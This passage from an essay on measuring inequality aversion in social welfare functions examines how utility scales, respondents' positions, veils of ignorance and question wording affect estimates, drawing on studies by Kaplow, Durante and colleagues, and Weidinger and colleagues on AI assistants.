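| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | £72 | £28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | £61 | £39 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | £56 | £44 |

Amartya Sen used a case like this against utilitarianism in a 1979 lecture. A researcher could also use such a case to separate g from alpha, provided that respondents accept the question's description of D. But the fruit experiments showed that answers also depend on whether the benefit meets a need or a taste, which neither g nor alpha captures.

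Without such questions, the split between people's utilities and the rule that combines them is a matter of convention. Layard and Oparina note that economists typically attribute the curve of a welfare function over incomes to the declining value of extra money, which makes the rule a plain sum. *Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income* (Kaplow, 2010) describes a case where the formula alone doesn't settle where the curve belongs. James Mirrlees's 1971 simulations of optimal income taxes apply a curved function to people's utilities, which looks like society's aversion to inequality. In 1982 Mirrlees explained that he was a utilitarian and had meant the curve as part of people's utility.

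Kaplow also criticises economists who choose the combined aversion directly. Nicholas Stern preferred a combined aversion of 2, which makes the social value of an extra pound inversely proportional to the square of income. This implies that utilitarianism is not egalitarian enough if people are nearly indifferent to risk, and too egalitarian if their g is above 2. So Stern's ethical position would depend on other people's preferences.

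### When money loses its value quickly

The formula for g below 1 is convenient, but g is probably not that low. According to Kaplow, most estimates of g from people's behaviour are at least 1, and many economists think it lies between 1 and 2. At g = 1, utility is usually taken to be the logarithm of income. Above 1, the standard utility formula makes all utilities negative. With g = 2 and alpha = 2, the formula for g below 1 would give a combined aversion of 2 + 2 × (1 − 2) = 0, which wrongly implies that a judge who dislikes inequality in utility, and knows that money matters most to the poor, doesn't care how incomes are distributed.

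Kaplow derives a more general relation:

aversion over income = g + η × alpha

Here η is the percentage by which utility rises when income rises by 1%. For the utility function x^(1 − g), η is 1 − g, which gives the earlier formula. Kaplow's main point is that g counts in full, while alpha is multiplied by η, which may be small.

In his example, one person has $10,000, another has $100,000, and utility is the logarithm of income. An extra dollar adds ten times as much utility for the poorer person, so a judge who adds utilities gives that person's dollar ten times the weight. A judge who multiplies utilities also considers their levels, which are about 9.2 and 11.5. Since 11.5 is 1.25 times 9.2, that judge gives the poorer person's dollar 12.5 times the weight, only a quarter more than the judge who adds.

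But the weight that the product gives the poorer person's dollar depends on the unit of income. If incomes of $10,000 and $100,000 are measured in thousands of dollars, their logarithms are about 2.3 and 4.6, and the product gives the poorer person's dollar 20 times the weight of the richer person's. In tens of thousands, the poorer person's utility is zero and the relative weight is infinite. The sum gives the poorer person's dollar 10 times the weight in any unit, because changing the unit shifts everyone's utility by the same constant, which affects the product's weights but not the sum's.

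Kaplow argues that the position of the zero is a factual question. The zero might be the income at which life is barely worth living, and people's willingness to pay for a lower risk of death gives some evidence about where that is. Suppose g is 2 and the zero is at £5,000 a year, so that utility is 1/5,000 − 1/x. Then η is 1 at an income of £10,000, 1/3 at £20,000 and 1/9 at £50,000. A judge with an alpha of 2 has a combined aversion of 4 at £10,000 but only about 2.2 at £50,000, compared with 2 for a utilitarian.

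We therefore learn very little about alpha from questions about the middle class and the rich. We learn more from questions about the poor, but the estimate then depends heavily on the choice of zero. Kaplow similarly concludes that disagreements about alpha matter more for designing support for the poorest than for dividing the tax burden between the middle class and the rich.

### Scores that stretch the scale

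A survey score for well-being avoids the need to convert income into utility, but the score itself may be a distorted version of utility. If the score is the square of utility, the scores (9, 1) and (4, 4) stand for utilities of (3, 1) and (2, 2). The scores tie at p = 0.5, but the utilities have equal sums of 4. A judge who is indifferent between these outcomes seems to have an alpha of 0.5 but is actually a utilitarian.

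If the score is utility to the power k, raising scores to the power p is the same as raising utilities to the power k × p. Layard and Oparina's alpha of 0.48 for life satisfaction corresponds to a p of 0.52. If their scores were squared utilities, the power on utilities would be 1.04 and the public would be almost exactly utilitarian. If they were square roots of utilities, the power would be 0.26 and alpha would be 0.74.

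This kind of distortion doesn't change the sign of p, because k is positive. A judge who maximises the product of the scores also maximises the product of the utilities, and one who maximises the minimum does so on either scale. Evidence that p is below zero is therefore more robust than evidence that it is, say, 0.3 rather than 0.6. This doesn't hold if the scale's zero is in the wrong place.

### Which comparisons each rule needs

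Amartya Sen and Kevin Roberts classified welfare functions by the comparisons of utility they require. The table shows which comparisons the power means require and which changes to the measured utilities leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged.

| Rule | Comparison it needs | Changes that don't affect its ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Levels: is A worse off than B? | Any increasing transformation, if it is the same for everyone |
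| Sum | Gains: does A gain more than B loses? | Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number, or adding a different constant for each person |
| Product | Proportional changes in each person's utility | Multiplying each person's utility by a different positive number |
| Other power means | Ratios between different people's utilities | Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number |

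The product is unusual because it doesn't require people's utilities to share a common unit. Moving from (9, 1) to (4, 4) divides A's utility by 2.25 and multiplies B's by 4, so the product rises. It would still rise if A's utilities were in units a hundred times smaller than B's. But proportional changes are meaningful only if each person's utility has a real zero. Adding 10 to every utility moves the zeros and reverses the product's ranking of these two outcomes.

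If the units differ between people, the error shows up in the person weights. Suppose a judge counts A and B equally, but A's measured utilities are twice as large as they should be. If the judge uses the sum (p = 1), the fitted weights will be 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, as if the judge favoured B. At p = −1 the weights are reversed, and at p = 0 they are correct. So a learned weight is evidence of favouritism only if the units are comparable.

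### Asking about well-being directly

One solution is to state the utilities in the question, as Weinzierl did, but this works only if respondents take the numbers at face value. Someone told that A's well-being is 9 and B's is 1 may treat the numbers like money and assume that a ninth unit matters less than a first. The estimate of their alpha would then be too high. A researcher could test for this by presenting the same numbers as incomes to one group and as well-being to another. If people think that each extra unit of money adds less to well-being, they should be less averse to inequality in well-being than in income. For example, if g and alpha are both 0.5, measured aversion should be 0.5 for well-being and 0.75 for income.

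Another way is to use life satisfaction scores, but the scale may not be evenly spaced or comparable between people. Layard and Oparina assume that it is both and offer some evidence. They cite Krueger and Schkade (2008), who asked people the same question twice and found that their two answers differed by a similar amount at every point on the scale. They also cite Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), who found that people give similar answers on a continuous line and on a scale with whole numbers. Layard and Oparina argue that the scores must be comparable because life satisfaction couldn't correlate substantially with people's circumstances and behaviour if everyone used the scale differently.

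This evidence supports treating the scores as informative, but it hardly shows that the steps between them are equal. Even if the step from 9 to 10 covered a larger change in well-being than the step from 2 to 3, people could be equally consistent at both ends of the scale and give similar answers on a continuous line. Correlations with people's circumstances do not help much either. If utilities were spread evenly between 0 and 10, their correlation with their own squares would be about 0.97, so squared utilities would correlate with those circumstances almost as well as the utilities themselves.

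Layard and Oparina told respondents to use "your own understanding of what each level represents". A utilitarian who thinks that moving from 9 to 10 improves a life half as much as moving from 2 to 3 would therefore rate the higher step at 50, and the median rating was 49. So we can't tell from the ratings whether respondents value an equal improvement less when it goes to a happier person, or think that the improvement is smaller.

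The estimate of alpha also depends on which point on the scale represents a life with no well-being. The median ratings for the steps that start at 3 and 9 were 83 and 49. These two ratings alone imply an alpha of 0.48 if that point is 0, 0.38 if it is 1, and 0.94 if it is five points below the bottom of the scale.

### What risky choices reveal

Economists often estimate g from the risks people take with their own money. Suppose B is indifferent between an income of £40,000 and an even chance of £10,000 or £90,000. Taking square roots of the incomes matches this indifference. The square roots of 10,000 and 90,000 are 100 and 300, which average 200, the square root of 40,000. So the estimate of g would be 0.5.

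Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that this step is logically flawed. The square root represents B's choices between lotteries, but B's well-being could be any increasing function of it. For example, B would make the same choices if B's well-being were proportional to income and B disliked risk. Hammitt finds the same flaw in estimates based on how people spread their spending over time, since people may just prefer smooth spending.

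The philosophers Matthew Adler and John Broome close this gap by assuming that people are neutral towards risk in their own well-being (the Bernoulli axiom). This makes the square root a measure of B's well-being, but it doesn't set the scale's zero point, because adding 100 to all of B's utilities would change none of B's choices. Utilitarians don't need a zero point, but without one p is undetermined for everyone else.

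Comparing people with different attitudes to risk requires a further assumption about how to scale their utilities. Suppose A and B both earn £40,000, and A is neutral towards risk, so A's utility is proportional to income. A common method gives everyone a utility of 0 at one reference income and 1 at another. With reference incomes of £10,000 and £90,000, A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.5, so B is better off. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, propose a different scaling, which ensures that transfers from rich to poor improve welfare. As Hammitt describes it, everyone at a chosen income, such as the poverty line, has the same utility and gains the same amount from an extra pound. If that income is £10,000 and A's utility equals income in thousands of pounds, A scores 40 and B scores 30, so A is better off.

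Both methods fit every choice that A and B make. But a judge who always helps the worse-off person would give the next pound to A under one method and to B under the other. So if we saw a judge give it to B, our conclusion about the judge's rule would depend on which method we used.

Hammitt also considers using something assumed to benefit everyone equally, such as a small increase in the chance of survival. If one person would pay £200 for it and another only £50, an extra pound must be worth four times as much to the second person. Income tax schedules aren't a better source of g either, because they show at most the social value of a pound in different hands, which again combines utility with the welfare function. Hammitt concludes that economists have to choose such weights by judgment. This seems right about the methods he reviews, but some choices are still less plausible than others.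 A g of zero, for example, would mean that £100 matters as much to a millionaire as to someone who can't pay the rent.

### Risk aversion and inequality aversion in the same people

Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, measured inequality aversion and risk aversion through choices between imagined societies and lotteries. They found a median relative risk aversion, the equivalent of g, between 2 and 3, which is higher than the range of 1 to 2 that Pirttilä and Uusitalo attribute to the study. They also found that most people are willing to pay to live in a more equal society, which is how they defined individual inequality aversion, so inequality aversion isn't only risk aversion.

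However, women and left-wing voters were more averse to both risk and inequality. Ferrer i Carbonell and Ramos (2019) report from the same study that more risk-averse people tend to be more inequality-averse, a relationship they say researchers had tested only in the lab, not on samples of the general population. Cooper and colleagues found no such link with politics, but they asked about life satisfaction, not income.

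However, the study does not separate g from alpha. Someone who would pay to live in a more equal society benefits from equality, so this preference is part of that person's utility. Alpha describes how a judge weighs people's utilities once they include such preferences. The study therefore adds a third quantity to separate from the other two.

It also has the odd consequence that welfare may fall when someone with a high income gets more, which Carlsson and colleagues illustrate with simulations. Suppose nine people earn £30,000 each and a tenth, who earns £200,000, gets another £1,000. With a g of 2, the extra £1,000 adds about as much utility as £22.50 would for one of the others. If each of the nine would pay more than £2.50 to avoid the extra inequality, the sum of utilities falls, and even a utilitarian would object to the raise. A researcher who looked only at the incomes would find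 that no power mean fits this utilitarian's judgments, because power means never fall when someone's income rises.

With a reliable estimate of g, we could solve the earlier formula for alpha. If aversion over income is 0.75 and g is 0.5, alpha is 0.5. But if g is 0.7, alpha is only 0.17, so a modest error in g changes the result a lot. If g is between 2 and 3, as Carlsson and colleagues found, the formula doesn't apply and we also need to know the zero of utility.

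### When the utilities are estimates

Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that estimated utilities are not completely accurate, but leave this problem to future work. These errors can bias the estimate of p as well as make it less precise.

Suppose half of a large population has a utility of 6 and the other half 2. A judge who ranks populations by the product of utilities considers this as good as everyone having 3.46. Suppose also that each measurement is wrong by 1, too high for half of each group and too low for the rest. The measured utilities are then 7, 5, 3 and 1, each for a quarter of the population. The power mean of these numbers is 3.46 when p is about 0.3, so the judge appears to have an alpha of 0.7 instead of 1. The errors add inequality that the judge never saw, so the judge seems less bothered by inequality than they are.

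Using a model's predicted utilities can have the opposite effect. A model that uses only a few facts about each person tends to predict utilities too close to the average. If it predicts 5 and 3 instead of 6 and 2, the data show less inequality than the judge responded to, and the value of 3.46 then implies a p of about −4, or an alpha of about 5. The stakeholder models in the food-donation project, for example, predict utility from eight features, such as travel time and poverty rates, but a stakeholder may also care about other things.

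Those models were also learned from comparisons, which show what a stakeholder prefers but provide no natural zero for utility. Since power means require positive utilities, someone has to choose a zero before estimating p. The units are also a problem, because standard statistical models of choice assign larger utility differences to people who answer more consistently, so a plain sum gives those people more influence.

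More judgments don't reduce any of these errors, but a researcher can find out how much they matter by estimating p again with different zeros, with a stretched or compressed scale, and with different assumptions about the size of the errors in the utilities. If p stays below zero in every estimate, the judge very probably gives strong priority to the worse off. If it moves between 0.2 and 1, the researcher can't tell from the data whether the judge is a utilitarian or cares about equality.

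## How much do self-interest and the judge's own position matter?

People's own position strongly affects their judgments when they know what it is. In one experiment, people who learned that they were among the ten highest earners in a group of 20 wanted a tax rate of 21% on average, while the rest wanted 83%. A welfare function inferred from such judgments would partly reflect the judges' own interests. Researchers try to avoid this by asking people who have no stake in the outcome, or by not telling judges which position they will have, but the two methods give different answers.

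The studies covered so far put their judges in different positions. The Finnish respondents had incomes and paid taxes themselves. Spectators split the workers' $6 but got none of it, and Cooper and colleagues' policymakers knew that a policy would affect them but not how.

| Position | What the judge knows | What it should remove | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Their own place in each outcome | Nothing | Self-interest, but also first-hand knowledge |
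| Impartial spectator | That the outcome won't affect them | Self-interest | Ignorance of other people's lives, carelessness, sympathy for people like themselves |
| Behind a veil of ignorance | That they will get one of the places, but not which | The chance to favour themselves | Their attitude to risk |

### People who know their place

Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, put the same people in all three positions. They had 336 Brown University students, in groups of 21, choose a tax rate for payoffs that ranged from $0.11 to $100 and were modeled on the US distribution of pre-tax income. The group shared the revenue equally. Students first chose as spectators, who would receive about $20, less a small charge for higher taxes in most sessions. They then chose as members of the group who didn't yet know their rank.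 In 7 of the 16 sessions, they then learned their rank and could change their choice.

As spectators, students chose an average tax of 49% when chance determined the payoffs and 37% when a quiz did. Once they knew their rank and their own money was clearly at stake, the source of the payoffs no longer made a systematic difference, even though one of the most consistent findings about fairness is that people treat luck and achievement differently. Some concern for others remained. Of the students who would have earned most with no tax, 31.5% still chose one, and those who had favoured high taxes as spectators also chose higher taxes when they knew their rank. Everyone took the three positions in the same order, so some may have wanted to look consistent, and others may have felt free to be selfish after being generous.

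Uncertainty about rank removes self-interest only if people can't guess their rank. When payoffs depended on the quiz, a computer game or family background, students who expected to come first or second chose an average tax of 3%, and those who expected to be in the bottom three chose 76%. On average, students overestimated their rank by 1.5 places.

Beliefs about one's rank matter outside the laboratory too. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a survey of 1,060 people in Buenos Aires by Guillermo Cruces and colleagues (2013), who told a random part of the sample their true rank in the income distribution. People who had overestimated their rank tended to demand more redistribution after the correction.

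Correcting beliefs about inequality in general has had less effect on support for policies. Henkel, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about Inequality and the Nature of Support for Redistribution*, surveyed a representative Swiss sample around the time of a vote on a highly redistributive proposal. Respondents vastly overestimated income inequality, but correcting them left their overall support for redistribution essentially unchanged. Schokkaert and Tarroux report a similar result from a US study by Kuziemko and colleagues (2015), in which information about rising inequality made people want less inequality but did little to increase their support for redistribution through the income tax.

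We would expect this if people care mainly about their own position, but the studies differ in country, question and policy. The rank correction also involves more than self-interest. Someone who learns they are poorer than they thought also learns that more people are better off than they are, which may change their view of what is fair.

### Why a veil and a spectator give different answers

In Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance, the judge has an equal chance of ending up in each position in society. The judge's expected utility is then the average of the utilities in all the positions, so a judge who maximises expected utility will choose like a utilitarian, whatever they think about fairness. In Rawls's version, the judge doesn't know the probabilities. Participants in nearly all the experiments do know them, so these experiments test Harsanyi's version.

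The same judge can therefore seem more averse to inequality as a spectator than behind a veil of ignorance. If a judge's g (how quickly extra money loses value as income rises) and alpha are both 0.5, their aversion to income inequality is 0.75 as a spectator, which combines the two, but 0.5 behind the veil if they consider only their own prospects. We could infer the judge's alpha from the gap if the two positions differed in nothing else.

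Traub, Seidl and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Study on Individual Choice, Social Welfare, and Social Preferences*, had 252 students in Hannover rank the same 12 lists of five incomes, each student from one of four positions. A few randomly chosen students were paid one euro for every thousand on the list. One group ranked the lists as lotteries that would determine their own prize. A second group's rankings also affected only their own payoff, but the instructions called the lists income distributions. A third group ranked the lists for themselves and four others, without knowing who would get which income. The last group ranked them for five others and received nothing.

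The table gives the share of choices that follow the transfer principle, the share that favour the more equal list when it has a lower average income, and the average scores of two lists. A list scored 11 if a student ranked it first and 0 if they ranked it last.

| Judge's position | Follow the transfer principle | Choose equality at the cost of a lower average | Score of 30,000 for everybody | Score of (0; 30,000; 40,000; 125,000; 125,000) |
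|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 65% | 46% | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Own payoff, described as incomes | 58% | 59% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Group including the judge | 46% | 64% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Others only | 62% | 55% | 5.3 | 4.0 |

The list with the zero scored about as well as 30,000 for everybody when it was presented as a lottery, but much worse as an income distribution in all three groups. A prize of zero leaves someone where they were, whereas a year without income is destitution, so zero means a different level of well-being in each case. But the judge's position can't explain the whole difference. The first two groups differed only in the wording and the year they took part, yet the second group's ranking was much closer to the uninvolved judges' ranking than to the lottery group's.

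Whether the judges with a stake seem averse to inequality depends on the measure. They were the most willing to give up average income for equality, but they also followed the transfer principle least often, mainly because they disliked the perfectly equal list. Traub and colleagues suggest that these judges wanted an acceptably fair distribution that still let them do better than others. Since their own places would be assigned at random, this motive is odd unless they hoped for a good place.

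Questionnaire studies also find that people judge differently as spectators than behind a veil of ignorance. Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner (2009), in *To be or not to be involved*, asked students to compare incomes in five regions of an imaginary country, either as outside observers or as people with an equal chance of living in each region. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, the observers followed the transfer principle more often, except in Israel. In Bosmans and Schokkaert (2004), *Social Welfare, the Veil of Ignorance and Purely Individual Risk*, Belgian students compared the pay at two firms that were each hiring 100 graduates. Choices behind the veil fell between spectators' judgments and purely individual choices under risk. Only 10% to 13% of respondents obeyed the axioms of expected utility, on which Harsanyi's argument depends.

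The difference also appears in judgments about health. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a survey by Pinto-Prades and Abellán-Perpiñán (2005) of 300 people around Barcelona, in which outside observers gave more priority to preventing deaths than people behind a veil of ignorance did.

### Is a veil more than a gamble?

Hörisch (2007), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, separated attitudes to risk from concern for others. Students in Mannheim decided how many of 12 units one player should pass to another, who would receive only half of what was passed. In the veil-of-ignorance version, they decided before learning which player they would be. In the risk version, they made the same choice under the same uncertainty, but there was no second person, so the choice affected only their own payoff. In a third version, they knew when they decided that they were the player who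 gives.

Schokkaert and Tarroux report that students in the published experiment, which had 167 participants, passed an average of 1.6 units when they knew their role, 3.1 in the risk version, where nobody else is affected, and 3.5 behind the veil. Hiding the role roughly doubled the transfer, but most of the increase also appears in the risk version.

We can convert the last two figures into degrees of aversion. Each unit passed takes one unit from the giver and gives the receiver half a unit, so at the best split the giver's payoff divided by the receiver's, raised to the degree of aversion, equals 2. Passing 3.5 units leaves payoffs of 8.5 and 1.75, which implies an aversion of about 0.44, and passing 3.1 implies about 0.40. If 0.40 is g and 0.44 combines g with alpha, alpha is only about 0.07.

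Participants varied widely around these averages. Of the participants, 44% passed the same amount in both versions, 35% passed more behind the veil, and the rest passed less. Hörisch found the extra concern for equality only among women. *Is the Veil of Ignorance Only a Concept About Risk in Loss Contexts?*, which adapts the design to losses, reports a difference even among men.

Schokkaert and Tarroux describe two other experiments with similar results. Frignani and Ponti (2012) found no significant difference between choices behind a veil and individual gambles among 192 students in Alicante. Heufer and colleagues (2018) gave 92 students in Xiamen 40 choices of each kind. They could not detect a difference for 51 students, while 24 gave more to the poorer person behind the veil than to themselves in the bad state of the gamble, and 17 gave less. For many people, then, choices behind a veil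 reflect little besides their attitude to risk.

### Groups and AI assistants

In *The Role of Information in Choices Over Income Distributions*, Herne and Suojanen (2004) found that groups whose members knew their places in the income distribution chose to maximise the lowest income more often than groups behind a veil of ignorance. Rawls had expected the veil to lead people to this choice, known as maximin. The groups without a veil also argued more about justice. Herne and Suojanen had predicted that equal bargaining power and a right of veto could lead to maximin without a veil. With a veto, people in the worst place can refuse a bad deal, and the others have to offer them reasons. The result may therefore reflect the bargaining position of the worst-off members more than anyone's impartial view.

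Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested whether people choose a different principle for an AI assistant when they don't know their own position. In five studies with 2,508 participants, members of a group gathered resources, some from much better positions than others. Participants chose between an assistant that would raise the group's total by helping those already doing well and one that would help the worst-off. Those who didn't know their position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. They also explained their choice in terms of fairness more often, and were more likely to stand by it after learning how it would affect them.

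Weidinger and colleagues conclude that neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explain the result. However, controlling for risk attitude may not remove all of its influence, because any measure of it is imprecise. A more direct test would offer participants the same choice as a gamble with nobody else in the group, as Hörisch did. The comparison also doesn't show what uninvolved spectators would choose. With only two principles on offer, choosing to help the worst-off doesn't imply maximin, because someone who maximises the product or wants a floor might well make the same choice.

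### When a stake changes what seems fair

Self-interest can change people's view of what is fair, as well as compete with it. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) asked pairs of participants to negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. Before negotiating, participants privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy.

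Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only afterwards. When they knew beforehand, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they found out afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and only 6% failed. Both groups had the same documents and bargaining incentives. Since an exaggerated prediction would have cost them money, participants probably believed their predictions. Knowing their side seems to have affected how they read the evidence.

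In *Fair Shares*, James Konow (2000) had participants divide money earned through joint work. Some first divided money between themselves and a partner, and later between two strangers. When dividing between strangers, they still leaned towards the rule that had suited them, compared with spectators who had never had a stake. So asking stakeholders to imagine that they are impartial may not undo a bias they have already formed.

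### Removing self-interest, and what goes with it

One remedy is to estimate self-interest separately. Durante and colleagues assume that each student values their own expected income, dislikes uncertainty about it, and cares about both the lowest income and the total income in the group. They estimate that about 81% of the weight falls on own income, 15% on its uncertainty, 3% on the lowest income and 1% on the total. A researcher who wants only the view of society can drop the first two terms. Under the remaining two, an extra dollar for the poorest person counts about four times as much as one for anybody else, because it raises both the lowest income and the total.

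That figure is uncertain, however, because the weights are so small that rounding alone allows anything from under three to eight times. The weight on the lowest income also rises to 10% when the researchers consider only payoffs that didn't depend on achievement. And the method assumes that the fairness terms are free of self-interest. If a stake changes what people think is fair, as in the lawsuit experiment, some self-interest will end up in the terms the researcher keeps.

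Spectators avoid this problem if they have never had a stake, which is a good reason to ask for people's judgments before giving them one, as Durante and colleagues did. Hörisch objects that spectators have no incentive to answer truthfully and can impose a harsh distribution on others at no risk to themselves. The Brown experiment partly addresses this objection because in some sessions higher taxes cost the spectator money. Students in those sessions gave up $2.25 on average, about a tenth of what they expected to earn, to reduce inequality among others by 41%.

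A more serious objection is that affected people know things that spectators don't. A parent knows what closing a school does to their child, and a patient knows what living with a disease is like. A spectator has only the researcher's description, and the fruit experiments show how much can depend on whether that description mentions a need or a taste. So disagreement between groups doesn't prove bias. In Layard and Oparina's survey, very satisfied people were less averse to inequality, perhaps because they want to protect their advantage or because they know how much the top points on the satisfaction scale are worth.

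I think the best solution is for affected people to report what each outcome would do to them and for spectators to judge how to combine those effects. This matches the distinction between utilities and the rule that combines them. The separation is imperfect because affected people can exaggerate their losses, and whether something counts as a need is partly a judgment about fairness. Researchers could check for exaggeration by asking people on both sides of a trade-off to estimate the same losses. They could also let spectators question people from each side and see whether the spectators' judgments change.

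Researchers can't apply any of these remedies to past decisions. An official who closed schools may have been thinking of re-election or of being blamed for deaths, and it is too late to put that official behind a veil of ignorance.

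## How much do the wording and format of the question matter?

A person with a fixed welfare function would rank outcomes the same way however a researcher described them. People's actual rankings change with the description, sometimes by large margins, and on hard choices they also change when people answer the same question again. The effect on an estimate of p depends on why the answers change.

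### The same incomes in different questions

In *Distributional orderings*, Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner (2012) examined how people rank distributions by giving each respondent one of seven versions of a questionnaire. The versions presented the same basic problem as a matter of inequality, risk, social welfare or justice, among others. They also considered whether respondents were personally involved in the comparison.

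A person with a fixed welfare function can give different answers to different flavors of the question. If two lists of incomes have the same total, the one with higher welfare has lower inequality on Atkinson's index. Someone who follows a power mean must therefore call the same list better and less unequal when comparing (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13), which both total 35. But when the totals differ, the same person can say that (4, 4) is less unequal than (12, 4) and that (12, 4) is better. Answers to the risk flavor can also legitimately differ, since a gamble over one's own income needn't involve concern for others. A question about justice may prompt people to ask how the incomes came about.

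In *Risk and Inequality Perceptions*, Amiel and Cowell had people rank income distributions in a context of either risk or inequality, and found that both the context and the level of incomes affected the rankings. The effect of levels is compatible with a power mean, because adding the same sum to every income can reverse how a power mean ranks two distributions. The effect of context means that an alpha estimated in one context may not predict answers in another. In the Hannover experiment, for example, students liked the list with a zero in it much less as an income distribution than as a lottery.

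Support for the axioms also varies with the presentation. The next table combines the results that Schokkaert and Tarroux report from Amiel and Cowell's 1999 study with those from Hannover.

| Presentation | Agree that higher incomes are better if nobody loses | Agree with the transfer principle |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, lists of numbers | 54% | 47% |
| Questionnaire, principle in words | 55% | 33% |
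| Paid ranking, judge behind a veil | 92% | 58% |
| Paid ranking, judge not involved | 83% | 62% |

Every power mean with positive weights satisfies the first axiom, so no value of p fits the questionnaire answers that conflict with it, which are nearly half of the total. Most of the paid rankings follow the axiom. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe an experiment by Beckman and colleagues (2002) in the United States, Russia, Taiwan and China, in which people behind a veil of ignorance rejected the axiom in only 10% of the relevant votes. In the questionnaire, most rejections came when only someone in the upper part of the list gained. As with the transfer principle, respondents may have thought that the poor feel worse when they fall further behind. The paid experiments differ from the questionnaire in several ways, so payment may not explain the difference in answers.

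The drop from 47% to 33% for the transfer principle may not be due only to the switch from numbers to words, because the answer options also changed. When comparing lists of numbers, students could choose either list or both. The verbal question also let them answer that "we cannot say" which program is better because other people's relative positions differ, which gave them a reason to withhold agreement. After reading the principle in words, students could revise their numerical answers, but only a small minority did. *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-Examined* criticises Amiel and Cowell for later shortening the verbal part of their questionnaires and accepting the remaining inconsistencies as normal.

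### Pictures, shares and losses

Pictures can make people's answers more accurate without changing the rule they follow. In the experiment on compromises in health policy, charts raised support for the option that the product rule selects. But among answers that followed either the sum rule or the product rule, the product rule's share was 76% without charts and between 79% and 87% with them, so most of the change came from fewer people choosing the option that neither rule selects.

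Presenting allocations as shares instead of amounts hides their totals. For example, (9, 1) becomes 90% and 10%, while (4, 4) becomes 50% each. A utilitarian prefers (9, 1) because its total is larger, but can't see this from the shares. If a respondent chooses the equal split, the researcher may wrongly infer inequality aversion from a choice made without knowing the totals.

Describing outcomes as losses requires a starting point, and changing the starting point can reverse a judge's preference. Suppose two people start with 10 each. Then (9, 1) means losses of 1 and 9, and (4, 4) means losses of 6 each. If they start with 12 each, the losses are 3 and 11, or 8 each. A judge who minimizes the power mean of the losses, with a power of 1.8, prefers (4, 4) when the starting point is 10 and (9, 1) when it is 12, although the final outcomes are the same. A researcher who looked only at final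 outcomes would infer a p below 0.5 in the first case and above 0.5 in the second.

This matters for the Finnish survey because its two questions seemed to start from different distributions. Schokkaert and Tarroux ask whether a preference for the status quo would also appear in real decisions or comes only from the questionnaire. Even if it does appear in real decisions, researchers still have to decide whether it should count. A libertarian could defend it as respect for existing property, while others would treat it as a bias to correct. If it reflects respect for property, a researcher who removes the effect also removes part of the respondent's view of fairness.

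Information about policies can also change how people rank distributions. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a study by Tarroux (2019) in which French respondents first ranked distributions of final income. When they then learned the average tax rates that produced those distributions, most changed their minds and chose a progressive tax policy. In the United States, Kuziemko and colleagues found that support for redistributive policies changed when they prompted people to think about how the government works or described specific policies to them. Schokkaert and Tarroux take this as a sign that distrust of the government, as well as people's views on distribution, keeps support low.

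### Beliefs about actual inequality

Many surveys ask only whether the government should reduce income differences. The answer depends on how large the respondent thinks those differences are. Schokkaert and Tarroux illustrate this with a study by Kuhn (2013) that used international survey data from 1992 and 1999 on East and West Germans. Respondents estimated what people in various occupations earn and said what they should earn. Kuhn calculated a Gini index from each set of figures and used the difference to measure how much redistribution each respondent wanted.

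East Germans of all ages wanted more redistribution than West Germans. Both groups considered the same level of inequality right, but East Germans believed that wages were more unequal. This difference in beliefs about actual wages, rather than values learned under communism, accounts for the whole gap.

The same problem can distort an estimate of alpha. Suppose a survey asks about a transfer from the rich to the poor that loses half the money, but doesn't state their incomes. Two respondents both have an alpha of 0.5. One thinks the rich earn three times as much as the poor, so a euro for the poor counts 3^0.5, or 1.7, times as much as a euro for the rich. This isn't enough to make up for losing half the money, so they reject the transfer. The other thinks the rich earn six times as much, which gives a factor of 2.4, and accepts it. If the true ratio is 4 and the researcher uses it to calculate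 alpha, they will conclude that the first respondent has an alpha below 0.5 and the second an alpha above it.

But Kuhn's result doesn't show that the two groups have the same alpha. Respondents thought some inequality was right, whereas a power mean with any positive alpha recommends equal incomes if redistribution doesn't reduce total income. So they must have also considered other things, such as effort or incentives, and these could differ between the groups even if the groups' ideal distributions were equally unequal.

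One solution is to tell respondents what people actually earn. The *Justice Evaluation of the Income Distribution (JEID) Scale*, developed with three German samples, gives respondents the earnings of five groups at different points of the distribution and records how just they think these earnings are. This removes misperceptions of the earnings, but respondents can still hold different beliefs about how people came to earn them.

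### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, their ability to work afterwards and their weight. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

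The researchers defined a participant's stability on a pair as the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%. Average stability was above 99% for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for three controversial ones. Participants differed widely, with some at 50% on a controversial pair and others at 100%. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 participants, stability on the pairs meant to be controversial was 90% to 95%.

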